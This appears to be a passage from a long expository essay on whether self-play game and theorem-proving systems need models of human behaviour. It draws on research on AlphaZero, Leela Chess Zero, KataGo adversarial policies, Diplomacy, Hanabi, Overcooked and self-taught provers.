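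Schut and colleagues call the teaching experiment a proof of concept, and four players are too few to support a much stronger claim. The puzzles before and after the teaching may have differed in difficulty. The players may also have learned only to expect strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games. A comparison group of grandmasters taught with random positions would have shown how much the particular concepts mattered, but players of this strength are scarce. The results are better evidence that people can learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves than that these players learned 13 specific ideas.

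### Why shared concepts are not a model of people

AlphaZero and human players have similar ideas about the queen because they have played the same game. A queen is worth more than a knight because it can reach more squares, and anyone who plays enough chess will discover this. This is a simpler explanation of these studies' findings than the idea that AlphaZero came to think like a person and so acquired a model of humans.

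If people had played chess badly for the last five centuries, or had never taken it up, and DeepMind had still written the same program, AlphaZero's training would have gone exactly as it did. It would have arrived at the same piece values, because no part of its training depended on what people thought a queen was worth. A network trained on human games would have turned out differently, because its training data would have changed.

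AlphaZero's later training also supports this explanation. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations first matched Stockfish's hand-written measure of threats more closely and then less closely. A system that was learning human judgement should have kept getting closer. A system that was learning chess would match human judgement while that was the best guide available, and move away once it had a better one. (The decline is not conclusive, because AlphaZero might have begun to store the same information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.)

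Knowledge of a game helps to predict how people play it, as the self-taught Go networks' predictions of professionals' moves showed. But the risk Kumar and Garrabrant describe comes from a system that has learned where people's judgement fails, and a concept such as king safety contains no information about when a tired grandmaster will forget to check it.

### A model of itself

AlphaZero trains only on its own games, so both of its outputs are forecasts of its own play. Self-play therefore gives it a partial model of itself as an opponent.

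Some of this forecasting takes place inside the network, before any search. One concept McGrath and colleagues probed for was whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move. Their probe became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's possible replies.

Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes Leela's moves, with the search switched off. Even without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. To test whether it looks ahead or relies on rules of thumb about the current position, they selected puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, which left about 22,500 of 900,000.

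In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has already computed the checkmate, its information about h4 should be important to that choice, even though the first move doesn't involve h4. This can be tested because Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square.

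Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions, copied the activations for a single square from the changed version into the original, and let the network finish. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the right move divided by the chance of not choosing it. In one of the middle layers, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out the square of the first move and the square they had changed, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

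They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, could cut the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict White's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

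This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose positions where it was likely to. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not reply on the same square as the first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly between positions. Even when the network looks ahead, it may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela seems to forget, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

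The evidence is clearer for Leela's own future moves than for the opponent's. Jenner and colleagues did not find that the square of the opponent's reply mattered as much, and they were not sure why. The reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles. It is also hard to tell whether a network like Leela predicts what the opponent will do or works out what the opponent should do, because the two are nearly the same in self-play.

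Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's training leads it to choose moves as if its opponent will play the best moves and has the same knowledge. Human players don't assume this, so in a position that should be a draw, a grandmaster may choose a slightly worse but more confusing move in the hope of a mistake. AlphaZero searches for the best move whether or not the position is confusing. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits AlphaZero's training, which never included an opponent who tired, panicked or ran short of time.

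### How a weak player can beat a superhuman one

Even when no people are involved, a program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that would expose its errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which uses the same general method as AlphaZero. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

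The attacking programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help during the game. The core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

These results complicate the usual argument that a program playing a game like Go needs no model of its opponent because it can prepare for the best reply. That is enough only if the program can find the best reply, and it has to search for it using its own network. If the network misjudges a certain kind of position, the simulated opponent misjudges it too. In training, both copies share this weakness, so neither learns to exploit it and the mistake rarely leads to a loss.

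The term "superhuman" therefore needs a qualification. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were called superhuman because of their results against opponents who were trying to play good Go or chess. Such results show how strong a program usually is, but they are weak evidence of how it would play in the worst position an opponent could force on it. People still have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play, but someone who knows the right trick can beat it repeatedly.

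This result is evidence both for and against the claim that a formal domain is enough. The rules of Go contained everything needed to reveal KataGo's error, since the scoring rule correctly recorded every one of its defeats. Training lacked an opponent different from KataGo, which could be another program, and nothing suggests that KataGo needed human games or knowledge of people. However, the adversaries beat a much better player by learning the faults of that particular opponent, so a model of a fallible opponent can be valuable even in a fully formal game. AlphaZero has little to gain from a model of human players only because it already beats them without one.

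### A simple game that self-play struggles to learn

Nim is far simpler than Go. Players take turns removing as many counters as they like from one of several heaps. In the usual version, whoever takes the last counter wins. More than a century ago, mathematicians worked out exactly how to win.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count how often each appears. For heaps of 3, 5 and 7, this gives:

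| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If every total is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every total even. Here the total of ones is odd, so taking one counter from any heap wins. The other 12 of the 15 legal moves lose.

Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, but it had great difficulty learning the game, and adjusting its settings made little difference. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available, unlike chess, where each side has its own pieces. By a standard theorem, the theory of Nim extends to other impartial games, and Zhou and Riis conclude that AlphaZero's method would need substantial changes to handle the whole class.

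The training loop helps explain the difficulty, because it works only if a rough judgement is better than none. This holds in chess, where a network that has learned only to count pieces will often be right about who is winning and can build on that. In Nim, a single counter can reverse the result, so a network that evaluates the heaps almost correctly may still be unable to identify the winning move. Zhou and Riis argue that even slight noise can break the feedback that learning relies on. They also tested whether the fault lies with reinforcement learning or with neural networks, which have trouble learning to tell odd totals from even ones. They think the difficulty involves more than telling odd from even.

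Nim is a formal domain in which self-play can generate unlimited games, yet AlphaZero's method has difficulty with it. A perfect verifier therefore does not guarantee success. The domain must also reward partial understanding, as chess and Go do, or the system needs another way to learn. This limits how far results from board games generalise to other formal domains, but it is not an argument for models of humans. People solved Nim by reasoning about its structure, and their solution does not depend on who the opponent is.

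## When does self-play fail without knowledge of people?

The winning strategy for Nim works against any opponent, and for related reasons AlphaZero did not need knowledge of its opponents in chess and Go. In other games with equally exact rules, knowledge of the other players helps, and programs that learn these games purely by self-play can do badly with people.

### A guarantee against any opponent

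Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for games of this kind with finitely many strategies. Let $A$ be a table of the first player's payoffs, with a row for each of that player's strategies and a column for each of the opponent's. Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. The first player's average payoff is then $\mathbf{x}^{\top}A\,\mathbf{y}$, and the theorem states that

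$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\min_{\mathbf{y}}\ \mathbf{x}^{\top}A\,\mathbf{y}=\min_{\mathbf{y}}\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ \mathbf{x}^{\top}A\,\mathbf{y}=v.$$

On the left, the first player commits to $\mathbf{x}$ and the opponent makes the most damaging reply. In the middle, the opponent commits first. Both orders give the same number $v$, the value of the game. The first player therefore has a strategy that earns at least $v$ on average against anyone, and the opponent has one that concedes at most $v$ on average.

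For example, suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and the second pays the first these amounts:

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 2 | −1 |
| First player: tails | −1 | 1 |

If the first player chooses heads with probability $x$, the average payoff is $2x-(1-x)=3x-1$ against heads and $-x+(1-x)=1-2x$ against tails. The smaller of these is largest at $x=0.4$, where both are 0.2. The first player then earns 0.2 per round on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

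Self-play tends to find such strategies because the program's copy learns to exploit any other strategy. If the first player chooses heads too often, the copy learns to choose tails, and the first player has to adjust. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that well-designed self-play converges to a minimax strategy in two-player zero-sum games, and that any finite game of this kind could in principle be solved with enough computing power and memory. Real programs only approximate a minimax strategy, which is why Wang and colleagues' adversaries could beat KataGo.

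The theorem guarantees a minimum, which may be far less than a player could earn. Against an opponent who chooses heads 70 per cent of the time, always choosing heads earns an average of 1.1 per round, while the minimax strategy still earns 0.2. A player who knows this habit can therefore earn 0.9 more per round, but will lose 1 per round if the opponent switches to tails and the player keeps choosing heads.

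### When the other player is a partner

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or right, and both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. A program that practises with a copy of itself will settle on one side, more or less by chance, and then score 1 every time with the copy, but it will score 0 with people who keep to the other side.

More self-play wouldn't help, because the two sides are interchangeable under the rules. Without data on the local driving custom, the program can guarantee an average of at most 0.5, by choosing at random. Language is a more elaborate custom of the same kind. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program that learned a cooperative game from scratch, with an open channel for messages, would almost certainly not end up using English.

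When a program assumes perfect play, human mistakes raise its score in a competitive game but lower it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that earns 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it aims for a joint result worth 8 points, but it gets only 1 when the human errs.

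### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. One unit can support another's move, including another player's, but only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to communicate through their moves.

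Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It learns much as AlphaZero does, but calculates an approximate equilibrium for each turn in place of the tree search, which does not suit simultaneous moves. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87 per cent on average, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. (Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses. A program trained specifically to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games.)

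The results were different in the seven-player game. Players who draw split the score according to how many centres they hold, so seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA in games with six copies of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games, and DORA averaged 11.0 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1 per cent, so each program did badly among players with different habits.

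Other programs' habits can cause trouble, just as human habits can. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, a single copy of one version scored an average of 7.5 per cent among six copies of the other, and 3.2 per cent when the versions were swapped. The two versions had probably learned different ways of cooperating. If one program habitually attacks from the north and its ally supports attacks from the south, the attack fails even though both plans are sensible.

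The two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy used the same map, rules and condition for winning. Both are zero-sum, so that property isn't enough for self-play to succeed without knowledge of people. The minimax theorem applies only to two players, and with seven, two can both gain at the expense of a third.

In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a successor, Diplodocus, to stay close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves in recorded games. In self-play, each simulated player $i$ then maximised

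$$u_i(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - \lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score when the players use the strategies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation of human play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's strategy $\pi_i$ departs from that imitation, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

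Suppose two moves have expected scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and people choose the better one only 10 per cent of the time. The best strategy under this formula makes each move's probability proportional to $\tau e^{u/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player chooses the better move about 15 per cent of the time, much as people do. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it does so about 94 per cent of the time. Diplodocus assumed a range of values of $\lambda$ for the other players and used a low value for its own moves, so it predicted fairly human behaviour from others and mostly played for points itself.

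Bakhtin and colleagues then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The comparison also included BRBot, which had learned the best replies to the model that imitated human play. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | Use of human games | Rank | Average score |
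|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull towards human play | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation of people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | None | 32 | 13% |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this is too much uncertainty to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. DORA's deficit, however, is hard to attribute to luck.

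Starting from human games did not prevent the problem. Another program began with networks trained on human games, but its ability to predict people's moves declined during the ordinary self-play that followed. In a test among various programs, it averaged 15 per cent, compared with 13 for DORA and 28 or 29 for the two versions of Diplodocus. Self-play led AlphaGo Zero to many of the moves that Go professionals choose because those moves are good against anyone, whereas a move in Diplomacy is often good only if the other players expect it.

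### Coordinating without human data

A program could learn people's customs from records of their behaviour, as Diplodocus did, or it could avoid relying on arbitrary customs. Researchers have tried the second approach in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25 points, and the game ends early after three mistakes.

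In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random start. The programs averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with each other. One program would hint at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner would take the hint as an instruction to play the second.

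Their remedy, other-play, changes the goal of training from the best score with a copy to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\right)\right].$$

$J$ is the expected score of the two partners' strategies, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. During training, each partner sees the game under its own random relabelling $\phi$. A code in which blue means "discard" then stops working, because one partner's blue may be the other's red.

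In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two strangers who both do this will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both players can identify without agreeing beforehand.

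In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained programs from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 when the programs also practised predicting whether cards were playable. Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. Mistakes ended 45 per cent of the other-play games early, compared with 85 per cent of the self-play games. These results are preliminary, and 15.75 is far below what the programs score with each other, but other-play made the program a better partner for people without using any information about them.

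Other-play can't solve the driving problem. Left and right are exact mirror images, so neither side stands out as the odd lever did, and other-play averages 0.5. Where people share an arbitrary custom, a program has to learn it from them. Hanabi also remains difficult. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still describe coordination with people as an open problem. Their challenge tests programs with partners built from a large collection of human games to imitate people, and gives developers only 3,079 games to learn from.

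### Human models or varied partners?

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They fill pots with ingredients, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. They can work much faster by dividing the tasks sensibly, and they lose time when they block each other.

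Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each of five kitchens, and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then trained a program to work with this human model and compared it with programs trained by self-play or in a group of other programs. In a study with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of program, the one trained with the human model earned significantly more on average. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

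The self-play programs had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited at it while their partner filled the other. In another they always went round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The differences were smaller with real people than with an imitation of them, which Carroll and colleagues suspect was because people adapted to the programs. If so, a team may succeed even when its AI has no model of humans, because the human can learn what the AI tends to do and work around it.

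Carroll and colleagues also considered that the human model might have helped only because it was erratic and exposed the program to more varied situations, not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that a program can learn to work with people by training with varied partners instead of human data. The researchers trained 32 programs separately by self-play and saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new program then learned to work with all 96. In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute cooking games. Teams with the new program delivered significantly more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, including a program trained with a human model. People also preferred the new program as a partner, though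 their preference for it over the one trained with a human model was only just statistically significant.

Training with incompetent partners was essential. When paired with an imitation of a human, the new program delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. Separate training runs produced partners with different customs, but that variety alone was not enough for the program to play well with people.

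Strouse and colleagues' result needs two qualifications. Their human model came from five recorded games per kitchen, of which only half went into training the partner, so they showed that varied partners can beat a crude human model, not that they beat a good one. They also settled on 32 training runs by testing different numbers with an imitation of human players. The program never trained on human data, but human data influenced its design. (The choice probably mattered little, since larger numbers gave similar results.)

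The program also had to learn to model its partner, even though it trained without human data. It had to tell whether the partner was skilled or hopeless and respond accordingly, which requires some ability to predict a fallible player. It learned this from imperfect programs that happened to resemble people in the relevant ways.

Training with artificial partners fails when people behave differently from all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper, describes a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. A program trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its practice partners had all learned to maximise the official reward, so none favoured tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues expected poor results in tasks where the official reward poorly predicts how people behave.

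Later work has mostly tried to generate better variety in training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners with different customs. In a test with 25 people on one kitchen layout, its program was the only one of four to score higher on average than an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. In its test, 73 people played with six types of program and rated how well each adapted to them. Researchers still rely on human data for testing. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) evaluates its programs with an imitation of human players as well as with real people.

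### Chess with a missing piece

Knowledge of people can also help in chess. In odds games, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The rules of play remain the same and the game is still zero-sum, but a program that starts without its queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play. The minimax theorem then guarantees it nothing better than a loss, and if every move loses, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. To win, the program needs to know which moves will lead this particular opponent to make mistakes.

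Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely and exploiting an opponent's mistakes. Choosing at random is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, but it only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock. Leela Chess Zero has versions for odds games that give up some safety to exploit human mistakes.

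Leela Chess Zero's *A New Era for Odds Games* (2024) reports that further training on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play made these networks substantially stronger. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies the opponent as Maia, a family of networks trained to imitate human players, but warns that the details may be wrong. The commenter also says that an earlier version got worse if it searched beyond about 1,000 simulations, because it found the refutations of its own best tricks. This would be expected of a search that assumes its opponent is as strong as itself.

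*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the knight-odds version performed at grandmaster level against people in its first three months, at about 2630 in rapid games and about 2700 in the faster blitz games on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. At one minute per player plus one second per move, it won about 178 games, drew two and lost none. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts the queen-odds version between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit.

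The importance of time suggests that Leela wins because people err under pressure. In a later post on odds games, a contributor to Leela Chess Zero (2026) expects its results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute people have to think. It is harder to say how much of its success comes from a human model. Training on odds games also taught the networks to play with a piece missing, which would help against any fallible opponent. Training the same network against an engine that makes random mistakes would help separate the effect of this practice from that of the human model.

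### What creates the pressure

Programs can have reason to model humans even in domains with exact rules, such as Diplomacy, Hanabi, Overcooked and odds chess. This happens when the result depends on how humans in particular behave, and a program cannot do as well by preparing for every possible player. AlphaZero could win at ordinary chess by preparing for the best reply, but a driving program cannot work out which side of the road people use through preparation alone.

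Poker is a useful test because it is known as a game of psychology. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies, and Bakhtin and colleagues list it with chess and Go among the successes of self-play without human data. Even how often to bluff can be calculated. Suppose the pot contains 1 chip and a player bets 1 more, holding either a certain winner or, as a bluff, a certain loser. The opponent must pay 1 to call, and will win 2 if the bet is a bluff. If a fraction $b$ of such bets are bluffs, calling earns $2b-(1-b)=3b-1$ on average. At $b=1/3$ this is zero, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. The player can bluff at this rate without knowing anything about the opponent's character.

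The bettor could win more by bluffing more often against a timid opponent and less often against a stubborn one. Whether a poker program gains from modeling people therefore depends on its objective as well as the rules. A program that only has to avoid losing on average can use the minimax strategy, but one that has to win as much as possible from a particular group of people would benefit from studying them.

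Six-player poker lacks the minimax guarantee, but self-play has still produced superhuman programs for it. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast this with Diplomacy, where training from scratch did not produce superhuman play. Poker players compete for each pot and have little need of allies, so a program that doesn't share their customs loses less than it would in Diplomacy. A program can therefore have little need to model people even in a game without the guarantee.

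## Can a machine learn to prove theorems from axioms alone?

A program looking for a mathematical proof has no opponent or partner, so it has none of the reasons for modelling people that arise in Diplomacy or odds chess. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it. Mathematics also has exact rules and a reliable verifier, which makes it an obvious place to try AlphaZero's method again. Several groups have built provers that start from axioms and practise on their own. These provers improve, but they are far weaker at mathematics than AlphaZero was at chess, partly because the rules of mathematics don't determine which problems a program should practise on.

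### Theorem proving as a game

A prover has a proof state instead of a board position. The state records what the prover has proved so far and what it still has to prove. The prover's legal moves are the steps that the logic allows, such as introducing an axiom or combining two known statements. A proof checker replaces the scoring rule.

In one way, learning to prove theorems is easier than learning Go. KataGo kept a serious weakness through training because its opponent was a copy with the same weakness. A prover may still fail to find a proof, but a proof checker will reject a faulty one because it doesn't depend on the prover's judgement.

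Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that the rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statement to prove. This is a more awkward difference from Go, where every game starts from the same position and the rules determine who has won. AlphaZero practised at a suitable level because its opponent was always about as strong as it was. A prover has no such opponent, and it could attempt infinitely many statements. If it picks them at random, most will be false, trivial or far too hard.

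### A proof in five moves

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, wanted to know how much a program could discover without any theorem library, human proofs, text or practice problems. They chose propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not" and "implies". Their agent starts with three axioms, in which $A \to B$ means "A implies B", $\neg A$ means "not A", and each letter can stand for any formula:

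- Ax1: $A \to (B \to A)$. If A is true, it is still true when one also assumes B.
- Ax2: $(A \to (B \to C)) \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))$. If A makes B imply C, and A also implies B, then A implies C.
- Ax3: $(\neg A \to \neg B) \to (B \to A)$. If B is false whenever A is false, then B implies A.

The only inference rule is Modus Ponens, which derives $Y$ from $X$ and $X \to Y$. The formulas that can be proved from the axioms with this rule are exactly those that are true whatever their letters stand for.

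The agent builds a proof on a stack, a pile of formulas in which it can only use the top ones. It has four possible actions. Three of them put an axiom on the stack, and the fourth applies Modus Ponens to the top two formulas. The agent has proved its goal when the goal is the only formula left. Its proof of $A \to A$ takes five actions:

| Action | New formula on top | Formulas on the stack |
|---|---|---|
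| Ax1 | $A \to (B \to A)$ | 1 |
| Ax1 | $A \to (B \to A)$ | 2 |
| Ax2 | $(A \to (B \to C)) \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))$ | 3 |
| Modus Ponens | $(A \to B) \to (A \to A)$ | 2 |
| Modus Ponens | $A \to A$ | 1 |

For the fourth action, the top formula on the stack has the form $X \to Y$, where $X$ is $A \to (B \to C)$. The formula below it is $A \to (B \to A)$, which is $X$ with $C$ replaced by $A$. Making the same replacement in $Y$ gives $(A \to B) \to (A \to A)$. The program removes the top two formulas from the stack and adds this one.

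For the fifth action, $X$ is $A \to B$. Replacing the $B$ in $X$ with $B \to A$ makes $X$ match the remaining copy of Ax1. This is allowed because letters in separate formulas are independent. $Y$ is $A \to A$, which contains no $B$, so the substitution leaves it unchanged.

### How failed searches become training data

The agent's neural network takes in the goal and the current stack and assigns a probability to each action. At first, the agent acts at random. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, the actions so far are a proof of that formula, whether or not it was the goal. The agent adds the formula to a store of goals and draws later goals at random from it.

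Suppose the agent is trying to prove something else and takes the five actions above. It has missed its goal but proved $A \to A$, so training treats the attempt as a successful proof of $A \to A$. This gives five training examples, each pairing a stack and the goal $A \to A$ with the action the agent took. The stack also held a single formula after the first action, which gives a sixth example, a one-step proof of Ax1. Training then makes the agent more likely to take these actions when given these goals.

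Each attempt lasts at most seven actions. With four actions to choose from, there are at most $4^7$, or 16,384, possible sequences, and the agent makes 204,800 attempts before it receives its first lemmas. A program could therefore find everything the agent can reach at this stage by trying every sequence. Learning becomes important once the agent has more actions to choose from.

The extra actions are lemmas, proved theorems that the agent can reuse. Ota and colleagues divide training into six generations. At the end of a generation, the program selects some of the discovered theorems and turns each into an action that puts the whole theorem on the stack. It selects them in two stages:

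1. It discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, $(A \to B) \to (A \to B)$ goes because it is $A \to A$ with $A \to B$ in place of $A$.
2. It ranks the rest by how hard they are for the agent to prove again, and keeps the hardest. If the agent has tried to prove a theorem $n$ times and succeeded $m$ times, its estimated success rate is $(m+1)/(n+2)$.

The added numbers in this estimate keep a few unlucky failures from counting too much. A theorem whose only attempt failed gets an estimate of 1/3, while a theorem with one success in eight attempts gets 1/5. The second ranks higher as a candidate lemma because its estimate is lower.

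Lemmas allow much deeper proofs within the same seven-action limit. A proof can put four formulas on the stack and apply Modus Ponens three times. If all four are lemmas that originally took seven actions each, the proof written out in full has 31 actions. Lemmas also give the agent many more moves to choose from. The agent added 20 lemmas after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, and none after the last. In the final generation it had 42 actions, which allow up to about 230 billion sequences of seven.

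### What the agent achieved

The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems. Ota and colleagues tested it on 30 problems from *Introduction to Metamathematics*, a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and found that it had proved 30 per cent of them. GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, solved about 23 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

That is a difference of about two problems, and the conditions were unequal. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the agent had made more than a million attempts at goals of its own. Ota and colleagues don't claim that their agent is generally better than language models. They use the comparison to show that the problems are hard to prove in this system. (It is easy to check that the statements are true, by trying every combination of true and false for the letters.)

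The lemmas also helped language models. When Ota and colleagues listed them in the prompt, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o proved more of the problems. One that GPT-5 solved only with this help was $A \to (\neg A \to B)$. It used two lemmas:

- Lemma 1: $\neg A \to (A \to B)$. Anything follows from a contradiction.
- Lemma 2: $(A \to (B \to C)) \to (D \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C)))$.

Lemma 1 is a familiar principle. Lemma 2 looks pointless, since it is only Ax2 with an irrelevant condition $D$ inserted, and it is not among Kleene's problems. But a proof can make good use of that condition:

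1. Modus Ponens on the two lemmas gives $D \to ((\neg A \to A) \to (\neg A \to B))$.
2. Combining this with Ax2 gives $(D \to (\neg A \to A)) \to (D \to (\neg A \to B))$.
3. Ax1 provides $A \to (\neg A \to A)$. Letting $D$ stand for $A$ gives $A \to (\neg A \to B)$, the goal.

The agent had found a useful lemma that a person would probably have thrown away. GPT-5 learned from human text, so the result also shows that lemmas found without human data can help a system trained on a great deal of it. However, this evidence comes from a single, very simple system of logic.

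### Where other provers get their problems

Poesia and colleagues' system, Minimo, generates its own problems. A conjecturer proposes new statements, and a prover tries to prove them using Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Both use the same neural network, which starts with random settings. Such a network would otherwise produce gibberish, so the program restricts it to symbols that could continue a well-formed statement.

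Minimo grades each proved statement by the probability the current network assigns to its proof. The 10 per cent with the least probable proofs count as hard, and the 50 per cent with the most probable count as trivial. The conjecturer learns to produce hard statements on request. As the prover improves, proofs that were once improbable become probable, so the conjecturer has to find harder statements. This helps keep the problems at a suitable level for the prover, as playing an equally strong opponent does in Go.

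Minimo proved only 10 to 20 per cent of its first conjectures, so it also learns from failed searches. For example, it might try to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 and prove along the way that 2 + 1 = 3. One search can produce hundreds of new true statements. When Poesia and colleagues removed learning from failed searches, the conjecturer eventually proposed only easy statements.

Minimo trained separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, a branch of algebra, in five rounds of 200 conjectures each. Its longest proofs grew from 5 steps to 11 in logic, 4 to 7 in arithmetic and 4 to 9 in group theory. It also got better at proving 35 theorems from Kleene's book and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Only the final version could prove that $(n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1$. The proof uses induction, which shows that a statement holds for 0 and that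 if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

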